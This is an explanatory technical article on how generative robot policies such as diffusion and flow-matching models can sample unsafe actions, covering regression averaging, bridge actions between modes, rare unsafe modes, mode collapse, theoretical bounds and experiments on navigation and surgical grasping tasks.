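# Safety risks of sampling actions from multimodal generative policies

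## How sampled actions can be unsafe

A robot policy is a program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Its input, called an observation, usually consists of camera images and joint angles, and sometimes includes an instruction in words. A generative policy learns a probability distribution over actions and randomly draws one from it, so the same scene can lead to different movements. Many current robot-learning systems work this way, most of them using diffusion models or flow matching, which are better known from image generation. Random sampling creates a safety problem because a policy that behaves well nearly every time may still occasionally draw a harmful action, or an action halfway between two good ones that is itself bad.

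Most of these policies learn by behaviour cloning. People steer the robot through a task while software records the robot's sensor readings and the operator's actions, and a neural network learns to reproduce those actions. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no reward signal and no trial and error on the robot. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard training objective, which measures only how far the policy's distribution is from the demonstrators'. This objective does not account for harm, so if the demonstrations include collisions, the policy learns to imitate those too.

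Current policies usually predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and the robot executes all or part of it before the policy looks again. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, introduced chunks to robot imitation to reduce compounding errors, in which small mistakes carry the robot into situations that no demonstrator visited, where the mistakes grow. A policy that commits to *k* steps at once makes *k* times fewer decisions, but the robot moves on old information until the policy looks again.

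A regression policy outputs one chunk per observation, and engineers usually train it to minimise squared error. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) describes a regression policy as a function of the observation *o* alone, *a* = π(*o*), and a flow-based generative policy as a function of the observation and a random vector *z*, *a* = π(*z*, *o*). For a given observation, *z* fully determines the generative policy's action, so the probability of a harmful action is the probability of drawing a *z* that the network turns into one.

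### One draw, step by step

*ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a flow-matching policy in enough detail to trace how it draws a single sample. The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and a language instruction and outputs robot actions.

In training, the procedure takes a demonstrated chunk *A* and some Gaussian noise ε of the same shape, picks a "flow time" τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

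*A*<sub>τ</sub> = (1 − τ)ε + τ*A*

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. The network receives the mixture, the flow time, the robot's state and features of the images and instruction, and learns to predict *A* − ε, the velocity that carries the noise to the demonstration in a straight line. At deployment there is no demonstration to aim for, only the learned velocity field. On LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark, one draw then goes like this:

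1. The large vision-language part of the model reads the images and the instruction once.
2. The policy draws the initial noise, which has the shape of a 16-step chunk. For an arm that takes seven numbers per command, that means 112 random numbers.
3. The network predicts a velocity *v* at τ = 0, and the sampler moves a quarter of the way along it: *A*<sub>τ+¼</sub> = *A*<sub>τ</sub> + ¼*v*. It does the same at τ = ¼, ½ and ¾.
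4. Software rescales the result into physical units, which gives 16 commands.
5. The robot executes eight of them. Then the policy takes a new observation, draws new noise and starts again.

Chunk length, number of integration steps and command rate vary by system. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the first flow-matching VLA to produce high-frequency chunks, used 50-action chunks and ten integration steps, and sent up to 50 commands a second. At that rate, one chunk covers a second of motion.

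The training loss here is a squared error, as in a regression policy, and Jia, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *MARS Policy* that the network does average, learning a mean velocity at each point. Sampling can still produce distinct actions rather than their average, because different initial noise follows different paths through the same velocity field and ends at different actions. Step 5 is therefore a fresh choice. Plain sampling does not tie the new noise to the old, so the second chunk can follow a different strategy from the first. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies*, observed such switches on real robots as hesitation and abrupt changes of direction.

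Diffusion policies also start from Gaussian noise, but their network predicts the noise in a noisy chunk of actions and the sampler removes it step by step. In *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the sampler also adds a little fresh noise at each step, so the initial noise alone does not determine the final actions.

Latent-variable policies draw a short random code and decode it into a whole chunk of actions in one pass. The best-known example, the ACT policy of Zhao and colleagues, learns such a code in training but sets it to zero at deployment. The running robot therefore does not use the code, as Kang (2026) stresses in *The Latent That Never Was*.

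Token-by-token VLAs generate actions the way a language model generates text. *OpenVLA* (2024), for example, divides each dimension of an action into 256 bins and predicts a bin for each dimension in turn. The actions of these models are random only if the decoder samples each token according to the predicted probabilities instead of taking the most likely one.

### Modes

A mode is a cluster of similar actions that has high probability in a given situation and is separated from other clusters. Datres and colleagues define this formally. For an observation *s*, the demonstrated actions fall into a finite number K(*s*) of sets, and the smallest distance between any two sets, Δ(*s*), is greater than zero. The action distribution is multimodal when K(*s*) is at least two. They describe each set as a valid strategy, but the formula requires only that the sets cover what the demonstrators did,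 so a tight cluster of demonstrated actions that led to collisions would also qualify.

Several actions can be right for one observation because the task leaves a choice open. In one of Jia and colleagues' test tasks, a robot can pick up a cup by the handle or the rim. Operators may also have different habits. Sometimes the demonstrator acted on something the cameras did not record, so the data contain two responses to what looks like one scene. The arm's geometry may also allow quite different joint settings for the same hand position. Not every observation allows several actions. In Jia and colleagues' navigation task, the routes divide at junctions, but there is only one way through a narrow gate. The length of the chunk also matters, since a short one may end before two routes have separated.

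The case for generative policies in robotics rested heavily on their ability to represent multimodal action distributions. Chi and colleagues argued in 2023 that a diffusion policy does this naturally and precisely, and they counted it among the method's key advantages. They illustrated it with Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can go around the block on the left or the right. Their policy went each way about equally often and stuck to its choice within a run, while two older methods favored one side and a third could not commit to either. Over 15 tasks, they reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods. Pan and colleagues have since disputed that multimodality explains such gains, because policies trained on the common benchmarks show little of it. In any case, the claim concerned expressiveness and task success rather than safety,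 and a policy that can represent every cluster of actions in the data can also represent the bad ones.

### Four failures

**Averaging by regression.** When demonstrations disagree, the action that minimises squared error is their mean, and the mean of two good routes may run into the obstacle that both avoid. Absolute error, the usual alternative, doesn't solve this, because minimising it gives the median of each number in the chunk separately, and Kang notes that those medians together can form a sequence that nobody demonstrated. An average can also be harmless, but Datres and colleagues attribute this to luck, since the task happened to tolerate the value in between. Averaging involves no sampling, but it is included here because generative policies are meant to remove this hazard, and any risk from sampling has to be weighed against it.

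**Bridge actions.** A bridge action lies between valid modes and belongs to none of them. A generative policy can produce one in a single draw because its output changes continuously with the noise. If one random vector leads to the left route and another to the right, some vectors between them lead to an action between the routes. The more sharply the network's output changes there, the fewer such vectors there are. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes the general point that sampling can capture several strategies without averaging them, but does not guarantee that an action is physically feasible.

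Software downstream of the policy can also produce actions that fall between two valid ones. Zhao and colleagues smooth their robot's motion by averaging the predictions of overlapping action chunks. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) give an example with two chunks that were each sound when sampled, an old one that goes above an obstacle and a new one that goes below it. Switching abruptly between them requires a violent acceleration, while blending them reduces the acceleration but produces poor actions.

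**Rare unsafe modes.** In this case, the harmful action comes from the demonstrations rather than from an error in the network. If a few demonstrators bumped something, the bumps form a small cluster in the data, and the policy gives that cluster a small but non-zero probability. Fitting the data more closely does not help, because the policy then reproduces the cluster more faithfully. Removing every imperfect demonstration would also remove examples of recovery, since a recovery and the mistake before it are often in the same recording. Black and colleagues kept lower-quality data in the first phase of training π0 because a model that sees only polished demonstrations rarely sees a mistake and does not learn to recover from one.

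A policy may undergo **mode collapse**, losing some of the demonstrated modes and producing only one or a few. *MOSS* (2026), a paper on controlling the modes of flow policies, notes that even in generative models, modes can become entangled or collapse during generation. Collapse is often harmless, and success rates can hide it. In a tissue-grasping task with two valid grasps, Datres and colleagues trained one policy that collapsed to a single grasp and still succeeded 85% of the time. Collapse becomes dangerous when the remaining mode is no longer available. Their example is an arm that has learned only one of the joint settings for a given hand position. If an obstacle or a joint limit rules out that setting, the policy cannot produce a safe alternative, even though one exists in principle. Sampling again does not help, because every sample comes from the same mode.

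Reducing one of these failures can make another more likely. Dropping modes can eliminate a rare unsafe one, but it can also eliminate the only safe route when something blocks the usual one.

### Unsafe actions and failed tasks

An action is unsafe if executing it causes harm or breaks a stated safety constraint, such as a minimum distance from people or a limit on force. This is different from task failure, which means the robot does not reach its goal. For example, a gripper that closes on empty air fails at its task without causing harm. A robot can also knock a glass off the table while delivering a cup, and a benchmark that checks only the cup's final position would still count this as a success.

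Robot-learning papers mostly report success rates, which provide limited evidence about safety. Yu and colleagues report that a real two-armed robot plugged in a charger in nine of ten trials, compared with four of ten with a much smaller backbone. This is good evidence of precision, but the success count doesn't show how hard the plug pressed against the socket in any trial.

Whether a command is safe depends on the situation in which it is executed. Moving five centimetres to the left is harmless if the space is empty, but can injure someone whose hand is there. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) therefore applies its constraints to the sequence of states that an action chunk produces when the robot executes it. Even stopping, which is usually safe for an arm above a table, is dangerous for a car in the fast lane of a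 motorway.

### A gripper and an obstacle

An invented example makes the four failures easier to compare. A gripper has to pass an obstacle directly ahead of it. The action is a single number, the gripper's sideways position in centimetres when it draws level with the obstacle, negative to the left and positive to the right. The obstacle spans −4 to +4. The gripper has no width, so it collides exactly when its position is in that range.

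All the demonstrations start from the same observation, and nothing in it indicates which way the operator will go.

| Share of demonstrations | Sideways position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −10 cm | passes on the left |
| 39% | +10 cm | passes on the right |
| 1% | +3 cm | clips the edge |

The clusters at −10 and +10 are the valid modes, and the one at +3 is a rare unsafe mode. Like a bridge action, it lies between the two valid routes, but it comes from the demonstrations rather than from the way the network joins the routes. Bridge actions here are the positions between the routes that no demonstrator used. Not all of them are dangerous. At +7, for example, the gripper would clear the obstacle by three centimetres. A gripper that clips the obstacle's edge may still arrive with its load, and a success rate would then count the run as a success. The three percentages are also enough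 to calculate where a squared-error policy would steer and how often a perfect imitator would hit the obstacle.

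## What theory predicts about averages, blends and rare actions

### Averages

Suppose an engineer trains a regression policy on the gripper demonstrations by looking for the single position *a* with the smallest average squared error. Let *A* be the position a randomly chosen demonstrator used, and μ its mean. The average squared error splits into two parts:

E[(*A* − *a*)²] = E[(*A* − μ)²] + (μ − *a*)²

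The first part is the spread of the demonstrations, which the policy cannot change. The second part is zero only when *a* = μ, so the mean is the best answer. The same algebra applies to each number in a longer action and to each observation, so a network with enough data and capacity ends up near the conditional mean, the average of the demonstrated actions for that observation.

For the gripper, the mean is 0.60 × (−10) + 0.39 × 10 + 0.01 × 3 = −2.07 cm. The obstacle spans −4 to +4 cm, so a gripper that moves to the mean hits it every time. This collision has a lower training loss than the safe route that most demonstrators took, with an average squared error of 94.8 cm² at −2.07 cm and 157.7 cm² at −10 cm. Deleting the 1% of demonstrations that clipped the obstacle would not help, because the mean of the rest is −2.12 cm. The average clears the obstacle only if more than 70% of the remaining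 demonstrators choose the same side.

A policy that adds randomness to the average can also hit the obstacle. Some policies output a Gaussian, and Datres and colleagues note that the best-fitting single Gaussian has the same mean that squared-error regression predicts. In this example, its standard deviation would be 9.7 cm, and 31% of draws would hit the obstacle.

By contrast, the median minimizes the total absolute error. Moving *a* slightly to the right takes it further from every demonstration on its left and closer to every one on its right, so the total error stops falling when half the demonstrations lie on each side. In the example, 60% of the demonstrations are at −10, so the median is −10 and the gripper passes safely.

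That result depends on the 60% majority, which doesn't always exist. If 49.5% of demonstrators went left, 49.5% went right and 1% clipped the edge, the median would be +3, the unsafe action. When an action consists of several numbers, taking the median of each can fail even if every demonstration is safe. Suppose the gripper can also pass over the obstacle, which is 15 cm high, and demonstrators split equally between three routes: 10 cm to the left at height 0, 10 cm to the right at height 0, and over the middle at a height of 20 cm. The median sideways position is 0 and the median height is 0, so the gripper hits the obstacle.

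### Averaging inside a flow policy

The velocity that a flow-matching network learns is also an average, and *When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues, 2026) gives its exact form. At position *x* and flow time τ, the best velocity is the average of *A* − ε over all pairs of noise ε and demonstration *A* for which the straight path from ε to *A* passes through *x* at time τ.

At τ = 0, the position is the noise ε, which carries no information about the demonstration, so the average velocity is μ − ε. A sampler that takes one full step from ε therefore reaches ε + (μ − ε) = μ. This means a perfectly trained one-step flow policy gives the same action as a squared-error regression policy, −2.07, for every noise draw.

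With more steps, the path gradually has fewer demonstrations it could still lead to, so the average covers fewer of them. *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Stéphanovitch, 2026) states the standard result that following the averaged velocities continuously carries the noise distribution to the target distribution, but real samplers take finite steps. *Training-Free Refinement of Flow Matching with Divergence-based Sampling* (2026) notes that where paths to different modes cross, the average velocity may point to the sparse region between the modes, and that better training does not remove the difference between the paths' velocities.

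The size of this effect is easy to work out for a simpler version of the gripper task, with half the demonstrations at exactly −10, half at exactly +10, and none in between. If 10 cm counts as one unit and the noise is standard Gaussian, the ideal velocity is

*v*(*x*, τ) = [tanh(τ*x* / (1 − τ)²) − *x*] / (1 − τ)

Following this formula with equal steps gives these collision rates:

| Integration steps | Draws that hit the obstacle |
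|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.008% |

These collisions come entirely from the step size, because the velocities are exact and no demonstrator hit anything. A real network adds its own errors. In the last of the ten steps, the ideal velocity near the center changes by 890 units for each unit of position, and a network is likely to smooth out such a sharp change.

Sujit and colleagues nevertheless found that large VLAs succeeded almost as often with one step as with the usual five to ten, although their trajectories became less diverse. This would make sense if the test scenes rarely offered two separate modes. The result is weak evidence that one step is safe where the routes divide.

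### Why some draws land between the modes

The bridge problem arises with any continuous map from noise to positions that reaches both routes, whether or not it uses flow matching and regardless of the number of steps. Such a map also sends some noise vectors into the obstacle. Vectors close enough to these do the same, so the probability of a collision is greater than zero.

The share of draws that land in the obstacle depends on the slope of the map from noise to position. The map's Lipschitz constant *L* is the largest change in position per unit change in noise. Suppose *L* is 80 cm, the input is a single Gaussian random number, and the policy goes left and right equally often. Crossing the 8 cm obstacle then takes at least 8/80 = 0.1 units of noise. Because the two sides are equally likely, this strip of noise is centered on zero, where the Gaussian density is about 0.4, so at least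 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of draws land in the obstacle.

More random inputs do not help. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved a version that holds for any number of them. If the policy gives a set of actions *S* probability P(*S*), then

P(within distance *r* of *S*) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(*S*)) + *r*/*L*)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Taking *S* as all positions to the left of the obstacle and *r* as 8 cm gives the same 4%. The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which says that among all regions with a given probability, a half-space gains the least when its boundary moves outwards by a fixed distance. The one-dimensional calculation is therefore already the best case.

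Reducing the collision rate to 0.1% would take a slope of about 3,200 cm per unit of noise. The slope can be smaller if the policy rarely takes one of the routes. If it goes right in only 1% of draws, a slope of 80 cm per unit of noise forces about 0.3% of draws into the obstacle. Fitting two separate clusters exactly takes a much steeper slope. For two equal Gaussian clusters at ±10 cm, each with a standard deviation of 2 cm, another result of Salmona and colleagues shows that the slope must be at least 5.4 km per unit of noise. A policy can be safe without an exact fit if its probability of unsafe actions is small enough.

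Sampling in several steps makes steep maps easier to build because the stretching multiplies from step to step. Stéphanovitch bounds the slope of the whole map by the exponential of the velocity field's maximum stretching rate integrated over flow time. A slope of 3,200 cm is 320 in units of 10 cm, and the natural logarithm of 320 is about 5.8. An integrated stretching rate of 5.8 can therefore be enough to produce that slope, although no single evaluation of the network is nearly that steep.

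Salmona and colleagues saw this advantage in experiments when they trained three kinds of generator on 50,000 samples from two equal Gaussian clusters. The two that produced a sample in one pass put about the minimum probability between the clusters that their slopes allowed. The third, a diffusion model, put less there even though its network's slope was fairly small. On images of two digits, however, the diffusion model got the proportions of the two clusters wrong. In a robot, the same kind of error could make a rare unsafe mode more common than in the demonstrations.

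Diffusion models can still generate samples that fall between the modes of their training data. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on numbers clustered narrowly around 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million samples. Some fell between neighboring clusters, where there was no training data. The ideal denoising direction changes abruptly between clusters, but the network had learned a smoother change. More training data and more sampling steps reduced the share of these samples.

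When Aithal and colleagues moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, fewer samples fell in the wider gap. If the map's slope is fixed, the Lipschitz bound predicts more samples in a wider gap, because a wider gap takes more noise to cross. But training can produce a steeper map when the clusters are further apart, so the bound alone cannot predict which pairs of routes a trained policy will blend.

### How many modes a smooth policy can cover

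Datres and colleagues extend the argument to any number of modes. Their Proposition 2 concerns one observation, with a smallest distance Δ between modes and a sampler of slope at most *L*. Let *N* be the number of modes to which the policy gives a probability above some threshold *t*. Then

*N* ≤ 1 + ⌊ [2(√(2π) |Φ⁻¹(*t*)| + 1) / (√(2π) *t*)] × *L*/Δ ⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The proof starts from the sets of noise vectors that lead to each mode. Two such sets must be at least Δ/*L* apart, so each can grow by half that distance without overlapping another. The isoperimetric inequality gives a minimum probability for each enlarged set, and these probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

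The bound shows that smooth policies tend to lose modes, but it is too loose to be useful in the gripper example. At a 1% threshold, the expression in square brackets is about 545. With *L* = 80 cm and modes 20 cm apart, *L*/Δ is 4, and the proposition allows up to 2,181 modes. There can be at most 99, because 100 modes with more than 1% each would exceed 100%.

Most of the slack comes from a simplification at the end of the proof. Just before it, Datres and colleagues have the inequality

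*N* × Φ(Φ⁻¹(*t*) + Δ/(2*L*)) ≤ 1

which allows at most 72 modes with the same numbers. The difference is larger still for the question of when a policy can cover only one mode. The published bound rules out a second mode only if the slope is below about 0.04 cm per unit of noise, while the earlier inequality does so below 4.3 cm.

A policy can cover both modes in this sense and still be very dangerous. With a slope of just over 4.3 cm, a sampler can give each route slightly more than 1% of draws, which is enough for both to count as covered. Nearly 98% of draws then land on neither route, and about 65% hit the obstacle.

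A corollary in the same paper shows that if *B* is the probability of landing outside every mode, then *L* × *B* ≥ (*N* − 1) × (Δ/2) × φ(Φ⁻¹(*t*)), where φ is the standard normal density. More modes therefore require a steeper map or more bridge actions. This bound is also conservative. For two modes at a 1% threshold and a slope of 80 cm, it guarantees only that at least 0.33% of draws land outside the modes, whereas the direct calculation for equal routes gives 10%, including the 4% that hit the obstacle. In simulated navigation tasks, Datres and colleagues measured bridge fractions from near zero to more than half.

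### Rare actions over many draws

Even a perfect imitator of the original demonstrations hits the obstacle in 1% of draws, because 1% of the demonstrators did. If each draw is harmful with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that *n* draws are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one harmful draw is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one harmful action passes 50% at 69 draws and reaches 63% at 100. Keeping that chance below 1% over 100 draws requires a *p* of about one in 10,000. A robot that draws one chunk a second, with the same risk each time, would need a *p* below about three in a million to keep it below 1% over an hour. *n* should include only draws made when a harmful action is possible. If the risk varies between draws, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

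Correlation between draws can greatly change the chance of at least one failure. With a 1% risk per draw, that chance over 100 draws can be anywhere from 1%, if the draws all fail together, to 100%, if every set of 100 contains exactly one failure. Suppose one workplace in ten has lighting that raises the risk to 10% per draw, and the other nine have no risk. Nearly every badly lit workplace will have a failure in 100 draws, and the others will have none. The average risk is still 1% per draw, but only about 10% of workplaces have a failure, compared with the 63% predicted by the formula for independent draws.

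In the extreme case, engineers choose one noise vector and reuse it, so a flow policy always responds to the same observation in the same way. If a scene has a 1% risk per draw, there is a 1% chance that they picked a vector that makes the robot fail there every time, and a 99% chance that it never fails there. The expected number of failures over 100 runs is still one, but the chance of seeing any drops from 63% with fresh noise on each run to 1%. The same vector leads to a different action in a different scene, so the risk can still build up as the scenes change. Diffusion samplers that add noise at every step need all of that noise fixed, not only the initial vector.

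### Comparing regression and sampling

The gripper calculations give very different risks for one draw and for 100 independent draws at the same obstacle:

| Policy | Hits in one draw | At least one hit in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-error regression | 100% | 100% |
| Single Gaussian | 31% | almost 100% |
| Absolute-error regression | 0% | 0% |
| Perfect imitator | 1% | 63% |
| Continuous sampler, two equal modes, slope 80 cm | at least 4% | at least 98% |

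Sampling looks far better than squared-error regression in this scene, which is a particularly bad case for averaging. Suppose instead that 80% of demonstrators go left around the same obstacle and 20% go right. The mean is then −6 cm, so the regression policy passes safely every time. A continuous sampler with a slope of 80 cm that goes right in 20% of draws hits the obstacle at least 2.9% of the time.

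Squared-error regression predicts the average action, so it fails every time in scenes where that average is unsafe, but not in other scenes. A sampler may fail occasionally in many scenes. Which method causes more collisions depends on how often the average is unsafe. If the average is unsafe in fewer than about 3% of scenes and the sampler causes a collision in 3% of draws in every scene, regression causes fewer collisions overall.

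Regression failures are also easier to find. In a repeatable scene, one trial shows that the average action hits the obstacle. A sampler with a 1% collision risk per trial has a 37% chance of completing 100 independent trials without a collision, so estimating *p* takes many more trials or a better method.

### When small errors grow

This section has so far treated each draw as a separate event, but an action also changes what the robot sees next. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that small imitation errors can grow exponentially even without multiple modes, when the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state.

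The analysis assumes a smooth system in which the effects of a disturbance die out exponentially, both when the robot is left alone and when the expert controls it. The learner sees only successful demonstrations and doesn't know exactly how the system responds to commands. The main theorem covers policies whose average action varies smoothly with the state and whose random noise, if any, has the same distribution everywhere. These include smooth regression policies and Gaussian policies with a fixed spread. For some problems of this kind, a learner can match the expert's actions on the demonstrated states with an error of order ε. But over *H* steps, every policy covered by the theorem has an execution error of at least a constant times 1.05^*H* × ε, up to a ceiling. The growth factor is about 130 over 100 steps.

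The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each system has an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other. Away from the demonstrated states, the learner cannot tell which expert's correction is right, and any smooth policy that imitates well on the demonstrated states makes errors grow in at least one system. A different training algorithm doesn't solve this, because the data don't show which system the learner is in.

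More complex random policies can do better, but they sometimes produce rare, large errors. Simchowitz and colleagues describe a policy that guesses between two opposite corrections at each step. A correct guess removes the error completely, and a wrong one roughly doubles it. In their example, the error would grow by a factor of 1.05 per step without control. With the policy, only one run in 1,024 still has an error after ten steps, but that error is about 1,700 times its original size. Their analysis caps the penalty for each run, so an outcome this rare adds little to the average, even if it means hitting a person and so matters most.

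For general random policies with a smooth average action, they prove a weaker lower bound, in which the large errors can be confined to very unlikely events. They show that if the system may be unstable without control, exponential error growth is unavoidable for some problems, whatever policy the learner uses. They also prove that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states and the expert reliably corrects disturbances.

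In simulations of the difficult stable system, a diffusion policy did better than squared-error regression, and executing chunks of four or eight actions helped further. Doing nothing or sending random commands outperformed both policies over long runs, because the system settled on its own. The regression policy's execution error rose during training while its validation loss fell.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, later proved that long enough chunks keep errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable without feedback from the policy. They argue that this condition often holds for robot arms that receive position commands, because a fast low-level controller tracks each position. For less stable systems, they recommend adding noise to the expert's actions while recording,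 so that the data include the expert's recoveries. Chunks can therefore make execution more stable for reasons unrelated to multiple modes.

### Assumptions behind the results

The mean and median results describe policies that have reached the minimum of their training loss, which real networks may not reach. The Lipschitz results apply to any continuous sampler, however it was trained, but they depend on the slope of the whole path from noise to action, not just the slope of the network at a single step. Adding fresh noise during sampling does not avoid the bound, because Salmona and colleagues count that noise as part of the input. Token-by-token VLAs avoid it because they choose between discrete bins and can jump from one route to another, but they can still learn unsafe actions from the data.

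Stéphanovitch's regularity theorems assume a target distribution whose support has no gaps, so they do not cover the two completely separate routes of the simplified gripper task. The theorems of Simchowitz and colleagues assume an expert with one action per state, so they do not show how errors grow when demonstrators disagree.

None of these theorems measures physical harm. The bridge bounds don't distinguish between a gripper that hits the obstacle and one that passes 3 cm from it unless someone specifies where the obstacle is. Even then, they give only the probability of contact, so a light touch counts the same as a full-speed crash.

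## Experiments in which the correct choices are known

Experimenters have to count bridge actions to learn how often a trained policy produces them, because a bound does not show the frequency. To do this, they need a task whose valid modes they know in advance, so that they can assign each sampled action to a mode or to none. Most such tasks are small simulations.

### Four navigation tasks

Datres and colleagues built four tasks in which a point must cross a unit square without touching the obstacles. The policy receives one small image of the starting scene and outputs all 60 positions of the route at once, so a single draw decides the whole run, as in the gripper example. Each task has 1,000 demonstrations, split evenly between the valid routes. Circle has two routes around the obstacles. Sequential has two binary decisions in a row, which makes four routes. Radial has 16 goals in different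 directions with obstacles between them, and Corridor has 16 gaps on the way to a single goal.

A route succeeds if it hits nothing, ends within 0.1 of a valid endpoint and is at least 80% as long as the average demonstration. The table gives success rates for regression and a flow policy. The last two columns come from the individual flow policies that Datres and colleagues examined for bridges.

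| Task | Valid routes | Regression | Flow, mean of three training runs | Flow, policy examined for bridges | Its bridge fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.00 | about 0 |
| Sequential | 4 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.99 | about 0 |
| Radial | 16 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Corridor | 16 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

Regression never succeeded because it predicted a route between the valid ones. Training with absolute error would not have fixed this, because when half the demonstrations go each way, every position between the two routes has the same total absolute error. The loss therefore would not steer the policy away from the obstacle.

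On the two 16-route tasks, Radial and Corridor, the flow policy's successful runs covered 98% to 99% of the valid routes, but more than half of its runs failed. Diffusion did about as badly, with success rates of 44% on Radial and 41% on Corridor, and none of the eight methods tested exceeded 52% on either task.

The experiment does not separate the effect of the number of modes from the effect of spacing, because 16 routes through the same square also lie closer together and leave less room for error. Not every failure is a collision, since a route that stops in the wrong place also fails.

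### Measuring the bridges

Datres and colleagues looked for bridges by moving gradually from one noise vector to another:

1. Fix the starting image, draw 4,096 noise vectors and turn each into a route.
2. Keep the noise vectors that give valid routes, and group them by mode.
3. Pick 100 pairs of vectors, *u*₁ and *u*₂, that lead to different modes.
4. For each pair, take 101 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them, *u*<sub>λ</sub> = (1 − λ)*u*₁ + λ*u*₂, and turn each point into a route.
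5. Count the share of these routes that are invalid. This is the bridge fraction.

They also measured how sharply the route changed where it switched modes. Relative to the distance between modes, the change per unit of noise was 7.9 on Circle and 17.7 on Sequential, but only 2.6 on Radial and 1.7 on Corridor. The tasks with less sharp changes had wider bridges, as the Lipschitz bound predicts, but four tasks that also differ in other ways are weak evidence for a general relationship.

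The bridge fraction of zero for Circle means only that the bridge was too narrow to detect. The policy switched routes within one step of the 101-point grid, so the grid could have missed a bridge much narrower than 1% of the line. For the same kind of policy, the appendix reports bridge fractions of 0.53 for Radial and 0.59 for Corridor, somewhat higher than the 0.46 and 0.55 in the main text.

The failure rate is a better guide than the bridge fraction to what happens when the policy runs, because the bridge fraction is not the probability of drawing a bad action. The noise in these tasks is a vector of 120 random numbers, and its length is nearly always between 9 and 13. The midpoint between two independent vectors has a length of only about 7.7, so much of the test uses noise that ordinary draws almost never produce. Radial's bridge fraction of 0.46 is close to its failure rate of 0.53,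 but this may be partly a coincidence.

The number of actions counted as invalid also depends on the threshold the experimenter chooses. In *Making two action heads agree*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm with two scripted routes around an obstacle. Their policy generates each motion twice, once as joint angles and once as hand positions, and they count a motion as invalid if it does not swing far enough to either side. In one environment, both versions were valid in 99.9% of samples with a threshold of 0.11 and in 73.8% with a threshold of 0.18.

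### How strong regularisation removes modes

Latent-variable policies can lose modes for a different reason. In training, an encoder turns the demonstrated action into a random code, and a decoder reconstructs the action from the code and the observation. At deployment there is no demonstration to encode, so the policy draws the code from a preset or learned distribution called the prior. To make these draws usable, the training loss includes a penalty, with weight β, that pulls the code for each demonstration towards the prior. But if the codes for left and right demonstrations both match the prior, the code does not indicate which route to reconstruct.

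Datres and colleagues derive a limit on β from this conflict. A policy that ignores the code has no penalty and some reconstruction loss *C*. The best policy cannot have a higher total loss, so its penalty *D* must satisfy β*D* ≤ *C*. *D* is also at least as large as the information the code carries about the action. Identifying one of two equally common routes with at most 10% error takes at least 0.368 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). On Circle, *C* was 0.459, so the best policy cannot meet that error limit if β is above 0.459 / 0.368 = 1.25.

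In practice, the modes disappeared at much smaller weights:

| β | Success on Circle | Success on Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 77% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 94% |
| 0.02 | not tested | 73% |
| 0.04 | not tested | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.31 | 17% | not tested |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A policy that produced only one valid route would have kept a high success rate. These policies had success rates of zero, so they no longer produced any valid route, as happens when a decoder has to average the valid routes.

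Very weak regularisation also has a drawback, as the 77% for Circle shows. The encoder's codes can drift away from the prior, so the decoder may never have learned to handle a code drawn from the prior at deployment. The same problem affected a variant that matches only the overall distribution of codes to the prior. Averaged over the four tasks, 72% of its routes were valid when the codes came from the encoder, but only 57% when they came from the prior.

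### Grasping tissue with a real robot

The same team tested a two-way choice with a surgical robot and a model abdomen. The robot had to grasp a piece of bowel on one side or the other of a marked region, which represented a tumour or other delicate tissue. Operators recorded 45 demonstrations for each side. The policies received only the position of the instrument's tip and the state of the gripper. Each policy had 20 trials.

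| Policy | Successful grasps | Grasps of the forbidden region |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 | 20 |
| Flow over actions | 19 | 1 |
| Flow over latent codes | 16 | 0 |
| Latent-variable policy that collapsed to one side | 17 | 2 |

This is the clearest physical demonstration of harmful averaging in these experiments. The regression policy headed for the forbidden tissue every time, even though it took a new observation after every two actions and so had many chances to drift to one side and stay there.

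Datres and colleagues counted forbidden grasps separately from other failures, and the two measures rank the policies differently. The flow policy over latent codes succeeded less often than the one over actions, but it never grasped the forbidden region, while the policy over actions did so once. With 20 trials each, that difference is too small to rank them on safety. A policy with a 14% risk per trial would get through 20 trials without a forbidden grasp about 5% of the time. The collapsed policy committed to a safe side and succeeded in 85% of trials, but it was inaccurate enough that two of its three failures were forbidden grasps.

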